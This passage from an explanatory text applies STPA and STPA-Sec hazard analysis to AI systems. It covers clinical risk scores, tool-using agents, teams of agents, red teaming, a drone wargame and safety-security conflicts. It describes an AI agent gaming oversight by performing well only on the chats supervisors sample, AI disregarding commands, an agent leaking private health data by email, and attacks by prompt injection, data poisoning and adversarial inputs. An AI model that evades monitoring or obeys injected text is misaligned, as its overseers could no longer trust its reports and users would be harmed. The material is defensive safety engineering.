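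The team drew seven main control loops and analysed two. In the patient-care loop, the score influences how the clinician treats the patient. In the data loop, the developers are the controller, and their control actions include defining the problem, setting the model's objective and choosing the data. Nine of the 13 unsafe control actions are in the data loop and so concern decisions that developers make long before a patient sees a doctor.

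One of the other four concerns a missing score, which the system shows as zero, so a patient prone to addiction looks safe. The hospital's queue software treated its unreadable letter the same way. The team marked timing as "not applicable" to the score, which looks like a gap in the analysis, because a score that leaves out last week's prescriptions is out of date.

The analysis also found that the model's objective did not match the programme's purpose. States adopted the scores to reduce addiction and overdose deaths, but according to Jatho and colleagues, the developers optimised them to reduce diversion, meaning the illegal distribution or misuse of prescription drugs. Diversion can fall while deaths rise if patients who lose their prescriptions buy drugs on the street. Nationally, diversion did fall and deaths did rise, but many other things affect overdose deaths. The team reports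 finding the mismatch in the first steps of STPA, whereas earlier researchers needed much more work to find it. However, the team relied on published research about these models, so they may have known what to look for.

They also found that the scores put pressure on prescribers. A doctor with many high-scoring patients may look careless, and can improve their own figures by refusing to treat those patients. No one records the pain that then goes untreated.

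The error rates make this worse. Jatho and colleagues cite research by Kilby on models built from similar data. Among patients with the top 1 percent of scores, only 11 percent were true positives, and they made up 37 percent of all the patients the score should have found. In a population of 100,000, about 110 of the 1,000 people with the highest scores would need help and 890 would not. Roughly 190 other people who needed help would have lower scores.

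Jatho and colleagues propose few specific design controls. Their requirements are deliberately "solution neutral", which leaves designers free to remove a risk, monitor it or train staff to avoid it. An engineer could still derive some controls by stating the opposite of the entries. For example, the screen would have to show a missing score as missing, and regulators could not judge doctors by their patients' scores alone. If a doctor dropped a high-scoring patient, someone would have to contact that patient, because otherwise nobody would learn what happened to them.

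### Whether analysts can use STPA on AI systems

Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, asked how much of STPA analysts would have to change for AI. The lead author analysed three systems:

- **A sepsis warning** for premature babies in the Netherlands, which uses linear regression to predict a dangerous reaction to infection. She drew on a meeting with its developer and a published paper.
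- **An insulin pump** in Canada, whose software learns each patient's dose by trial and reward. She met two researchers every month.
- **A text-to-image tool** for making storyboards, a type of system that *Beyond the ML Model* (2023) uses to compare STPA with FMEA. She interviewed eight people and ran a workshop with 15.

She drew three system boundaries for each case, covering parts of development as well as use, and checked her results against the literature and with specialists. The four steps worked with a few adaptations, which the researchers turned into a guideline for people without safety training. Four graduate students tried out a draft of the guideline.

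Most of the adaptations are in step 1. The storyboard case includes losses of creativity and diversity, which a safety engineer might not think to list. Rismani and colleagues therefore recommend starting from regulations, published lists of algorithmic harms and consultation with affected communities.

The control diagram can also depend on policy, which an analyst can't determine from the code. The sepsis warning is feedback if the doctor is free to ignore it, but if the hospital requires the doctor to act on it, the same warning is a control action from the software to the doctor.

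Many of the loss scenarios came from how teams work. Model developers often use a dataset that another group collected earlier and have no way to report problems back to that group. In the storyboard case, a responsible-AI analyst might not have time to review the data before launch.

The study shows that a well-informed researcher can complete each step for three quite different systems. It didn't test whether she found more hazards than she would have with another method, or whether a product team would get the same results. Rismani and colleagues add that a diagram of commands and feedback represents shared decisions and social influence poorly, and that a careless analysis can give false assurance.

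Time is another obstacle. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) describes STPA as labour-intensive and dependent on experts. In *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022), 30 industry practitioners interviewed about STPA and FMEA thought the methods could usefully structure their work, but expected trouble fitting them into fast-paced machine-learning development. These were first reactions from people who had not yet adopted either method.

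### Prompts for causes specific to AI

In step 4, an analyst used to valves and brakes may not think of the ways a learned model can go wrong. To help, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) wrote a set of prompts for analysts in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*. They assume a simple loop in which people supervise a system that contains an AI. The supervisors' commands include software updates, new instructions and shutdown, and they get feedback by monitoring the system's outputs.

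They tried the prompts on an imaginary intelligence agency, whose AI agent reads suspects' chats and flags bomb plots. The hazard is an unidentified plot. The table lists their main prompts as questions.

| Part of the loop | Questions to ask | Example from the chat monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisors' decision rule | Are constraints missing or out of date? Did someone relax them because no accident had happened yet? Do people depend on the AI too much to switch it off? Can they act fast enough? | Staff keep relying on the agent after it makes errors |
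| Supervisors' process model | Do they misjudge the AI's goals, its abilities or its behaviour in new conditions? Could it behave well only under test? | Suspects adopt new code words, and nobody notices that accuracy has fallen |
| The AI system | Could it disregard a command because it has other goals, or ranks the intended ones differently? | Training to value privacy leads the agent not to flag some plots |
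| Actuator | Could a command arrive late? Could the AI treat a genuine command as coming from an impostor? | Testing and approval delay an update while suspects change their wording |
| Sensor | Could the AI's output mislead the supervisors, or overload them? | The agent can predict which chats supervisors will sample, and performs well only on those |

A prompt is only useful if it leads to a requirement. In the sensor example, the agency could choose its sample at random after the agent has finished, and take the original chats directly from the messaging company. These steps would help whether the agent was hiding its errors or just happened to do better on the usual sample, so the analyst wouldn't have to determine which was true.

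Some scenarios involve an AI that disregards a command for a good reason. For example, supervisors might order an agent to flag every use of a certain word, and the agent might not do so because the false alarms would overwhelm the intelligence officers. If the supervisors treat this as disobedience and force the change through, they raise the risk. An analyst who checked only whether the AI obeyed would miss this problem.

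Barrett and colleagues call their table preliminary. It covers only the operating phase and one simple loop with human supervisors. It leaves out managers and regulators, interactions between several AI agents, and systems in which the AI is itself the controller. They did not compare the prompts with any other method, and they worked through the only example themselves.

### Rules for agents that use software tools

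Some language-model systems only give people information. *Using System Theoretic Process Analysis to Advance Safety in LLM-enabled Software Systems* (Schulker, 2024) considers an assistant that answers questions about military planning orders, which can run to more than 100 pages. A language-model agent also takes actions, with the model repeatedly choosing a step, calling a software tool such as a calendar, and adding the result to the text it works from.

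*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that resolves calendar clashes using tools that list events, change events and send emails. A user books an appointment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a meeting with a colleague. The agent moves the meeting and emails the colleague the reason. This discloses the user's private health information even though each tool works correctly and no attacker is involved.

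To prevent this, Doshi and colleagues start from the stakeholders' values, as in any STPA. The user values privacy and the other attendees value prompt notice, which gives two requirements. Emails must leave out private information unless the user authorises sharing it, and the agent must promptly tell every attendee about a change.

A language model may not follow such requirements reliably, so the next step is to turn them into conditions that another program can check. The privacy requirement becomes a rule about data flow. Only attendees may see event details, anything derived from private data is at least as private, and no email may contain data that its recipient is not allowed to see. The notice requirement becomes a rule about order, under which the agent must send one email to every attendee after each change to an event.

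Developers then sort actions into four groups:

- **Blocked:** private data may not flow into an email.
- **Required:** an email to each attendee must follow every change.
- **Allowed:** the first such email needs no approval.
- **Confirmed:** the user decides whether an email may include private details.

A program outside the agent would check each tool call before it took effect, and the agent could not bypass this check. The program would need to know which data are private. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard that currently provides such information only as optional hints. Doshi and colleagues propose compulsory labels for what a tool can do, whether data are confidential and whether an output is trustworthy. A label could also be "unsure", which would trigger a question to the user.

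The idea was tested on a formal model written in Alloy, a language whose analyser searches every sequence of steps up to a set length. Without the rules, the analyser quickly found sequences in which private data reached an outside email. It found none once the rules were added, and the agent could still create an event, move it and notify people.

The guarantee depends on correct labels. If a supplier's calendar tool labels a medical appointment as public, the rule lets it through. Rules can also conflict. Doshi and colleagues mention the cautious option of blocking all emails once the agent has listed the calendar's events. But the agent has to list events to find a clash, so under this option it could never send the emails that the other rule requires. Doshi and colleagues had not yet built the checking program or measured how much useful work the rules would prevent.

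### A small example

Suppose a council's housing-benefit office has an agent with two tools. One opens a claimant's record, and the other sends messages. One hazard is that a message containing a claimant's private details is on its way to someone with no right to see them. Two unsafe control actions lead to it:

- The agent sends details from a record to a person whom the claimant never authorised, such as a landlord who asks about late rent.
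- The agent sends details to a former partner, who used to manage the claim, after the claimant has withdrawn permission.

A single rule covers both. Once the agent has opened a record, the messaging tool must block every message from that session unless the recipient is on the record's list of authorised people when the message is sent. If the agent has opened two records, the recipient must be on both lists. The rule doesn't depend on the message's text, so rewording the message won't get around it.

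The rule also blocks useful work. The agent can't ask an employer to confirm a claimant's hours or ask a landlord whether the rent has gone up. In the same session, it can't tell a stranger the office's opening times. If the agent writes 200 messages a day and 30 are to people who are not on the list, the rule stops all 30, though perhaps only one would have revealed anything improper. Checking those 30 would take a member of staff an hour and a half, at three minutes each.

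The office could avoid some of that loss by answering general questions in a separate session that never opens a record. Contact with the landlord is harder to handle, because even a standard message asking for the current rent on a flat may reveal that the tenant has claimed benefit.

Blocking a message can also cause a loss. Suppose a claimant changes her email address but the list still has the old one. The tool blocks a reminder that her payslips are due on Friday, so she misses the deadline and loses income. The analysis therefore needs a second hazard, that a claimant has not received a notice in time, and a requirement that staff deal with blocked messages before any deadline in them passes.

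### Teams of agents

When several agents share a task, each may do its own part while none is responsible for the safety of the result. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found across 12 tasks that teams of agents could behave less ethically than a single agent running on the same model. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) investigates the cause and possible remedies.

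In the researchers' main experiments, one manager agent divided a programming task among eight coder agents that could not message each other. Every agent in a team ran on the same Claude model. The researchers repeated the experiments with five models, typically about 30 times for each arrangement.

One task was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The instructions were to catch at least 95 percent of cases and to keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, but the budget covered treatment for only 14, so the agents had to choose between the goals. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the detection rate of the team's program was 59 percentage points lower than that of the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and 5 points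 or less for the other two models.

The other task was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation, although the false articles attracted the most views. Mythos Preview had a gap of 3 points on this task, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A developer therefore can't predict how a team will behave from the model's capability or from its results on a different task.

The next table gives the average improvement in safety score over the ordinary team, in percentage points, with the single agent for comparison.

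| Arrangement | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 12.4 |
| Group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Safety document | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Safety lead and document | 31.8 | 8.5 |

The safety lead was a coder responsible for the safety of the finished program, with permission to change any file. The safety document was a specification that the manager wrote before dividing up the work. Using both was the most reliable remedy, though with Opus 4.6 the news recommender still scored 8 points below the single agent's. Reviewing each coder's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. On the sepsis task, telling every coder that safety was their personal responsibility didn't work either, nor did having them refer all concerns to the manager.

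Control theory offers a plausible explanation. The ordinary team had a goal for the whole program, but no coder had both the job of testing it and the authority to change all of it. The safety lead had both. An analyst can look for this gap in a control diagram by asking, for each constraint on the finished product, which agent checks it and can correct any part that breaks it.

Srinivasan and colleagues also had a language model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the complete program, noticed harm and tried to fix it. These three behaviours accounted for 84 percent of the single agent's advantage on the sepsis task but only 16 percent on the news task, where unassigned responsibility therefore explains much less. The researchers did not assign the behaviours at random, so neither figure proves that the behaviours caused the advantage. The safety document seems to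 have worked differently, by making the coders' individual decisions more cautious.

A program can raise its sepsis score by treating more patients as well as by recognising sepsis better. A program that treats everyone catches every case, but at four times the permitted cost. The remedies may therefore have led the teams to favour a different goal without making their programs any better at recognising sepsis.

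In a further test, teams of agents wrote consulting proposals for ten clients, some of whom made unethical requests, such as help evading sanctions. With Opus 4.1, adding an independent ethics lead with authority over the team raised the team's ethics score above the single agent's. The gap between team and single-agent scores on this task was smaller for most of the newer models. The researchers did not test models from other companies.

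## How to include deliberate attacks in the same analysis

STPA-Sec is the form of STPA that includes deliberate attacks among the causes of a loss. In *Systems thinking for safety and security*, Young and Leveson (2013) proposed that security analysts start with how a system's structure allows it to enter a vulnerable state that an attacker can then exploit. Analysts had usually started with threats, asking who might attack and how.

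The losses an organisation won't accept usually fit on one page and stay the same whoever attacks, whereas a list of threats is never complete and goes out of date as attackers learn. Designers also control their own system but not the attackers. If they prepare only for a skilled foreign agency, they may still lose files to a bored employee with too much access.

The first three steps are those of an ordinary STPA. In the fourth, analysts also ask how someone could deliberately cause each unsafe control action. In the council's housing-benefit office, the messaging tool blocks every recipient who isn't on the claimant's list of authorised people. Besides the risk that the list is out of date, analysts would consider that this block gives attackers a reason to target the list. A former partner could phone the office, pretend to be the claimant and ask staff to add the former partner to the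 list, and the tool would then let the messages through. The analysts therefore add a requirement that staff confirm any addition using contact details the office already held.

An attacker can also overload a safeguard. In the hospital, a person must read every referral letter within two working days. If nurses read 400 letters a day in order of arrival and someone sends 1,000 fake ones overnight, the genuine letters behind them wait two and a half days. The hospital therefore also needs to limit how many letters one sender can submit.

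Many of the problems that analysts find by using STPA-Sec can occur without an attacker. For example, *Hazard Analysis of Military AI Systems Using STPA-Sec* (Harguess, 2025) examines an AI decision aid and lists outputs that bypass validation, late feedback in urgent situations and interfaces that erode operators' trust.

The method also has limits. Johnson and Kelly (2019), in *An Assurance Framework for Independent Co-assurance of Safety and Security*, cite a car-industry case study in which STPA-Sec worked best at the concept stage and was not enough on its own. A control diagram doesn't show software versions or network ports, so analysts need other methods to find flaws at that level. *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices* (2025) compares the available software tools, all of which generate loss scenarios only semi-automatically. *SAMD* (2026),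 which presents a tool for finding ways to feed false data to medical devices, adds that the existing tool WebSTAMP has limited ability to automate the analysis of external threats.

### Where an attack enters the control loop

Learned models are vulnerable to some attacks that conventional software is not. In *Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems*, Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham (2026) name three, each of which corrupts a different part of the control loop.

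Poisoned training data corrupts the process model. Suppose someone who can edit the hospital's training records marks one clinic's urgent letters as routine. The model learns a false rule before it is used and then misclassifies genuine letters from that clinic. Tests on records from the same source would not reveal the problem, because the test labels contain the same error. The hospital would need to control who can change the records and test the model on independently labelled letters.

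Misleading inputs corrupt the feedback. The training was sound, but an attacker prepares an image or document that the model misreads. The warehouse workers in yellow vests were an accidental case of this. A second, different source of information helps because the attacker then has to manipulate both.

Injected instructions corrupt the commands. A language model receives its orders and the material it works on as one stream of text, so a sentence hidden in a letter can have the same effect as an order from the hospital. The control diagram shows the letter as feedback, with an arrow pointing up to the model. In an attack, the letter acts as a command, and its writer becomes a controller that the diagram omits. Designers can limit the damage by restricting what an agent may do after it reads text from an untrusted source.

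All three attacks can lead to the same unsafe control action, a low score for an urgent letter. A defender who starts from that action can protect against it before knowing which attack to expect.

### Threat catalogues and red teams

An analyst still has to know that such attacks exist, and a threat catalogue helps with this. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI-enabled systems. Its entries come from observed attacks and from realistic demonstrations by red teams, which attack a system so that its owners can improve it. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that a project with 16 companies added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies. Much of the new material concerns language models and agents. ATLAS now has monthly releases, and users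 can filter techniques by maturity.

A catalogue gives analysts concrete attack methods they might not think of. Someone with only a control diagram could write "the camera feedback is false" and never consider a printed pattern that hides a person from a vision model. But a catalogue is the same for every organisation, so a benefits office can't learn from it that its list of authorised recipients is the best target. STPA-Sec and a catalogue therefore work well together, because analysts can use STPA-Sec to identify where an attack would matter and the catalogue to find ways it could happen.

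Red teams can find flaws that nobody has catalogued, but many AI red teams attack only the model. According to *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026), most AI red teaming focuses on prompts that get a model to break its rules, and includes little analysis of who would attack or why. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) compares 99 papers on AI red teaming with 69 on conventional cyber red teaming. Every AI paper involved an attack on an AI component, but none reported scanning the surrounding system or exploiting its ordinary software. None of the cyber papers reported an attack on an AI component. Each group therefore overlooks openings that the other would try, and real attackers use whichever part of a system is weakest.

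In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025), Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta argue that a red team should start before there is a model to attack, by asking whether the problem needs AI at all. The team should then continue through design, data and use until the system is retired. Microsoft's staff reached a similar starting point from practice in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025). Their first lesson is to understand what the system can do and where people use it.

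The model still needs testing because some of its flaws have no known fix. As Sinha and colleagues note, researchers have spent over a decade studying images that fool classifiers, with little progress on making the classifiers robust. A team that tested only the computer network would not learn how easily the model fails, or how much protection the rest of the system must therefore provide.

Some researchers want to keep AI red teaming separate from cybersecurity. They argue that AI is fundamentally different from other software, that it needs its own centres for reporting vulnerabilities, and that cybersecurity practices would hold back a field that is changing so fast. Sinha and colleagues reply that attackers don't recognise the distinction. Both sides can be partly right, since a flaw without a patch may need different disclosure rules even if one team tests the whole system.

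### The drone wargame

Walsh and colleagues at the Software Engineering Institute, a research centre at Carnegie Mellon University, used a wargame to test what happens when attackers and defenders both reason about the whole system. The system was a swarm of drones that watched the perimeter of a military base. One person supervised the swarm and told an AI agent what they wanted. The agent used software tools to send commands to the drones' flight control, and a computer-vision model reported what the sensors detected.

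The defenders, called Blue, used STPA-Sec to anticipate attacks and choose countermeasures. The attackers, called Red, did not know how Blue had built the system, so they worked out what any such system would have to do: plan a mission, turn the plan into actions, keep the drone on its route, avoid obstacles, and recognise what to report. Blue's design included all five. Red then looked for unsafe control actions, giving preference to attacks that would work against many possible designs.

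Both teams listed the same four losses. Blue put death or injury first, while Red put the loss of sensitive information first. Their hazards also largely matched, although Blue missed the hazard of a drone becoming uncontrollable. Part of this agreement may come from both teams using a version of the same method.

Three of Red's attacks had the same aim, to stop a drone raising the alarm about an intruder:

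- **Intruders disguise themselves as friendly forces.** Blue identified its own people with printed tags that a camera can read, so the attack failed. This result assumes that intruders can't obtain or copy a tag.
- **Intruders wear patterns that confuse the vision model.** Blue had considered special training and image processing to weaken the effect. Only a practical test could show whether they would work.
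- **Intruders create a distraction.** The drones automatically leave their route to investigate ambiguous signals, so Red produced some elsewhere. Blue had no countermeasure, and the attack succeeded.

In the distraction attack, the vision model and the flight control both worked as intended, so a red team that tested only the model would have found no fault.

The red team proposed 21 attacks, and 20 were relevant to the system. The blue team had not anticipated 11 of the 21, and 10 were at least partly successful. Of the 20 attacks that Walsh and colleagues name, only five or six directly target a learned model. Others include jamming the radio, draining the batteries and overwhelming the human operator with alerts from several drones.

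The exercise covered one scenario and took place on paper. Red chose which attacks to propose, so 10 out of 21 is not the probability that a real attack would succeed. Walsh and colleagues don't report how many of the successful attacks Blue had anticipated. Defenders need to know this to decide whether to work on better countermeasures for the attacks they foresee or better analysis to find the ones they miss.

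They conclude that STPA-Sec enables defenders to anticipate attacks. The Blue team anticipated 10 attacks, but no other team defended the same system with a threat catalogue or by brainstorming, so the exercise can't show how much the method contributed. A better-supported, practical result is that the wargame sorted the attacks into those that a countermeasure seemed to stop, those that needed a new countermeasure and those that needed a test flight.

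### When safety and security requirements conflict

One of Red's attacks made sensors fail in order to trigger the drones' fail-safes. A drone that lands when it loses a sensor protects people on the ground, but it leaves part of the perimeter unwatched.

The warehouse robot has the same weakness. It must slow to 0.5 metres per second when its input looks unfamiliar, so anyone who can put a strange object in front of its camera can repeatedly cut its top speed to a quarter. Removing the rule would endanger workers, but designers can reduce what an attacker gains by slowing only the robots near the object and sending someone to look after repeated triggers. They also have to consider that frequent false alarms may lead a supervisor to make the detector less sensitive, which would let an attacker weaken a safety measure without tampering with the software.

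Urgent patches cause a different conflict, because security engineers want to install them at once but safety engineers have to revalidate the system after a change. Johnson and Kelly point out that several major patches can arrive in less time than the analysis takes. If a patch came every 30 days and revalidation took 45 days, no version would be both up to date and fully validated. Learned models make this worse, because retraining a model to fix one flaw can change its behaviour on unrelated inputs, so engineers can't easily limit retesting to the part they changed.

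Menon and Vidalis, in *Towards the Resolution of Safety and Security Conflicts*, list many such conflicts. These are some of them:

| Situation | Usual safety preference | Usual security preference |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker has taken over one component | Bring the whole system to a safe state first | Isolate and examine the component |
| An attack is under way | Stop the harm immediately | Sometimes let it continue, to collect evidence or protect something more valuable |
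| Choosing backups | Use several different designs, so that one fault can't disable them all | Avoid extra suppliers, since each is a possible way in |
| Sending commands | Keep the link simple and its timing predictable | Encrypt it, sometimes with random delays |
| After an incident | Share the details widely | Restrict details that could help other attackers |

Safety and security engineers also calculate risk differently. Safety engineers often multiply the likelihood of a failure by its consequence and treat the two as independent. For attacks, the two are linked, because a target can attract more attackers if they can do more damage there. If the possible damage doubles, the risk may more than double.

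### How to resolve a conflict

Analysts first have to notice that two requirements conflict. Agbo and Mehrpouyan, in *Conflict Analysis and Resolution of Safety and Security Boundary Conditions*, use a test from John Thomas's work on STPA. Requirements conflict if providing a control action and withholding it would each be hazardous in the same context.

Their example is an automatic door that stays shut when it detects a metal object such as a gun, but must open in a fire. Let f mean that the fire alarm is sounding, m that the door detects metal, and o that it opens. The two requirements are then:

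(not f or o) and (not m or not o)

If f and m are both true, the first requirement is that the door open and the second is that it stay shut. Together the requirements imply "not f or not m", so the door can meet both only if the events never coincide. They would rarely coincide by accident, but an armed person can set off the fire alarm on purpose.

Agbo and Mehrpouyan give such formulas to a solver, a program that searches for contradictions, and apply the approach to a model of a chemical plant. A solver can check far more combinations than a person can, but only for requirements that somebody has written down, and it can't decide which requirement should take priority when they conflict. In their explanation, Agbo and Mehrpouyan also mistakenly derive "a or not a" from "a or b" and "not a or b", when the correct conclusion is b. The formula "a or not a" is always true, so it rules nothing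 out.

Menon and Vidalis propose to settle conflicts through defence in depth, meaning several overlapping layers of protection. If designers favour safety at one point, they add another layer to cover the security weakness this creates, and the reverse. Agbo and Mehrpouyan object that extra layers can introduce conflicts of their own. Designers can combine these ideas in one procedure:

1. Write both requirements in the same form, with the controller, action and context, and link each to the loss it prevents.
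2. Check whether any context makes them incompatible, and whether an attacker could create that context.
3. Look for a design that satisfies both.
4. If there is none, decide which requirement gives way in that context, and name the person with authority to decide.
5. Add a layer of protection for the requirement that gave way.
6. Analyse the changed design again, and update the safety and security evidence it affects.

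A simple solution at the third step is a door that always opens from the inside but not from the outside, which lets people escape and keeps an armed person out. A new conflict appears at the sixth step, because firefighters carry metal tools and have to get in. The building needs a way for them to open the door, such as a key in a locked box, and somebody has to control access to the box.

An urgent patch for the warehouse robots may require the fourth step. Suppose attackers are already exploiting a hole in the robots' network software, and the patch closes it. The site could disconnect the robots from outside networks for a few days while engineers test the patch on a small group, starting with the requirements that depend on network messages, such as delivery of the emergency stop. If the robots can't work offline, the named person has to choose between stopping them and installing the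 patch before testing is finished, with the robots running at reduced speed. The site should agree on that person before the first urgent patch arrives.

### One process or two

The analyses so far suggest that safety and security engineers should work together, but specialists disagree about how closely. In *AI Security and AI Safety Need a Common System Engineering Approach*, Neal Ziring, a technical director at the US National Security Agency, argues for common engineering principles throughout a system's life, from model training to operation. He reasons that safety and security both depend on how the AI fits into the rest of the system and on how people's behaviour affects it. Ziring argues from principle and gives no results from projects that have tried this approach.

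Farahmand, who opposes separate assessments, also thinks the security community should stop trying to build perfect systems and accept, as other engineers do, that a system can be safe enough. He proposes a shared method of calculation and illustrates it with cars that have a suspect emergency brake. These cars crash more often, but a cyberattack might be influencing both the brakes and the crashes, and nobody has data on the attacks.

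Some invented numbers show how the calculation works. Suppose half the cars have the suspect brake. In an emergency, 40 percent of those cars and 10 percent of the others react late. The share that crash is:

| | Suspect brake | Other brake |
|---|---|---|
| Car reacts late | 10% | 4% |
| Car reacts in time | 3% | 1% |

Overall, 5.8 percent of the cars with the suspect brake crash (0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 3) and 1.3 percent of the others do, which is a gap of 4.5 points. If the brake affects crashes only by delaying the reaction, the differences within each row must come from the hidden attacks. Averaging each row removes these differences and gives crash rates of 7 percent for late reactions and 2 percent for timely ones. The crash rate would then be 4 percent if every car had the suspect brake (0.4 × 7 + 0.6 × 2) and 2.5 percent if none had it, so the brake explains only 1.5 of the 4.5 points.

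The calculation fails if attackers can also delay the reaction directly, for instance by interfering with the obstacle sensor. A security expert has to judge whether they can, and a mechanical engineer has to judge whether the brake could cause crashes in any other way. Neither could do the calculation properly alone, which supports Farahmand's case for collaboration but doesn't show that they need to belong to one team or follow one process.

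Johnson and Kelly prefer separate safety and security processes, with fixed points at which the teams exchange information. They argue that unified methods ignore how differently the fields work. Safety engineers value openness, whereas security engineers sometimes have to keep information secret, and an attacker can use a detailed safety argument to find a system's weaknesses. Security teams are often much smaller, so their members can't attend every safety meeting. Specialists in one field may also be overconfident when judging the other. Johnson and Kelly would link the safety and security records so that a change to a vulnerability prompts an update to every related hazard. They had not yet tried their proposed framework on a project.

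STPA-Sec allows a compromise in which the two teams agree on losses, hazards and the control structure together, since these don't depend on intent, and then look for accidental and deliberate causes separately. The wargame gives some support for this, because Red and Blue largely agreed on losses and hazards, but Red thought of 11 attacks that Blue had not. The teams would meet again to compare causes and resolve conflicts before finalizing the requirements. After that, they should meet whenever there is a new patch, a newly published attack or a safeguard that staff keep overriding.

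## How to choose a hazard-analysis method

According to Leveson (2013), STPA has the same goals as any other hazard-analysis technique. But the techniques rest on different assumptions about causes, so they lead analysts to different hazards.

The hospital's referral queue is a good test. Suppose its designers analyse it before the accident, and that each evening a clerk checks the day's scans for any too poor to read. The software still has no field for the model's "unreadable" flag, so it loses every flag.

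### Fault trees and quantitative risk models

Bell Laboratories developed fault tree analysis in the early 1960s for the Minuteman missile (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015, *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*). Analysts start with one known unwanted event and work down through its causes, marking whether each cause is enough alone or needs others. They finish with the minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of basic events that would cause the unwanted event.

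In the hospital, the unwanted event is an urgent letter that waits unread for more than two working days. In one cut set, the scan is unreadable and the clerk overlooks it. In another, the model scores a readable letter too low and the nurse doesn't get that far down the list in time.

Probabilities turn the tree into a number. Suppose 2 percent of urgent letters scan badly and the clerk overlooks 5 percent of those. Suppose also that the model scores 3 percent of readable urgent letters too low and the nurse fails to reach 40 percent of these in time. The chance of a dangerous delay is then:

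0.02 × 0.05 + 0.98 × 0.03 × 0.4 = 0.0128

With ten urgent letters a day, the hospital would delay one about every eight days.

This calculation is accurate only if the tree is correct. A designer who trusted the specification would assume that a bad scan causes a delay only if the flag also fails, and might estimate the chance of a flag failing at 1 in 1,000. The designer would then calculate that bad scans delay one urgent letter in a million, when they actually delay one in 1,000 because the software loses every flag. Multiplying the probabilities also assumes that the events are independent. If most bad scans arrive on hectic Mondays, when the clerk overlooks 30 percent of them, delays from bad scans are about six times as likely.

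Quantitative risk modelling extends this arithmetic to the amount of harm. Analysts break a scenario into steps, estimate each probability from records or expert judgement, and calculate the expected harm, usually as a range. Over 250 working days, the hospital would delay about 32 urgent letters. If between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 of those delays made a patient's illness worse, they would harm between 0.3 and 3.2 patients a year. This estimate helps managers decide whether to pay for a second clerk. But the model covers only scenarios that somebody has identified, so it can't replace the search for hazards.

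### FMEA

Analysts using FMEA work upwards from the parts to the consequences. *Beyond the ML Model* sets out the usual steps. Analysts list what each part or process step has to do, how it could fail, and the effect, cause and existing checks. They score severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10, then multiply the three scores to get a risk priority number. The hospital's designers might produce these entries:

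| Part | Failure | Severity | Likelihood | Difficulty of detection | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Scores an urgent letter too low | 8 | 5 | 9 | 360 |
| Scanner | Produces an unreadable image | 8 | 4 | 3 | 96 |
| Queue software | Crashes | 4 | 3 | 1 | 12 |

The table gives a team a short, prioritized list. It leaves out the lost flag because the queue software sorts by score, as designed. The designers also gave the scanner a low score for difficulty of detection because they believed the flag would reveal bad scans.

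The priority numbers can also mislead, because a failure that rarely occurs but kills someone can get the same number as a daily nuisance. For example, scores of 10, 2 and 5 multiply to 100, and so do scores of 2, 10 and 5.

### HAZOP

HAZOP, short for hazard and operability study, comes from the chemical industry. A team goes through the design one connection at a time, states what should happen there, and applies guide words such as "no", "less", "late", "part of" and "other than". For each deviation that makes sense, the team records causes, consequences and safeguards.

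For the link between the model and the queue software, the guide word "no" suggests a score that never arrives, "less" suggests a score that is too low, and "part of" suggests a score that arrives without its flag. The missing flag is the hospital's actual problem, and the team would find it only if they had described the intended message as a score plus a flag.

HAZOP assumes that harm begins with a departure from the intended design, so it is weak where that design is wrong. The hospital told the nurse to stop when the day's appointments ran out, so stopping is not a deviation. An analyst using STPA would start from the constraint that a person must read every letter within two working days, and would then identify both the lost flag and the instruction to stop as reasons the nurse might leave a letter unread.

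### FRAM and STECA

Safety researcher Erik Hollnagel developed FRAM to analyze work that people constantly adjust. It assumes that the adjustments that usually make work succeed occasionally combine to cause an accident. Analysts describe each activity by its input, output, preconditions, resources, timing and controls. They learn from staff how each activity varies, then trace how the variations could combine.

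For example, the hospital's clerks might scan letters in batches, and the nurse might finish early on clinic days. Either habit is harmless alone, but a letter that misses the last batch before a clinic day could wait much longer than anyone expects. FRAM produces a map of such dependencies, without probabilities or a ranking. It needs interviews and observation, so it works best in a workplace that already exists.

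STECA (Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis), which Cody Fleming developed with Leveson at MIT, is for projects that exist only as a written concept. It shares STPA's view of causes. Analysts turn the document's statements into controllers, commands and feedback, then look for responsibilities that nobody holds or that two controllers share. If a proposal said "the AI will find urgent letters and staff will act on them", an analyst would ask who reads the rest. The analysis produces a list of missing requirements while the design is still easy to change. Researchers have applied both FRAM and STECA to organisations that develop AI.

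### Comparisons between the methods

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner's experiment provides the clearest numbers, though it did not concern AI. Three groups of seven students analysed software for a train door, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Each group applied every method once, to a different system each time, with two hours of training and two hours for the analysis.

| Average result | Fault trees | FMEA | STPA |
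|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all safety requirements reported | 23% | 33% | 44% |
| Share of the types of requirement covered | 30% | 60% | 70% |
| Time taken | 88 minutes | 94 minutes | 116 minutes |

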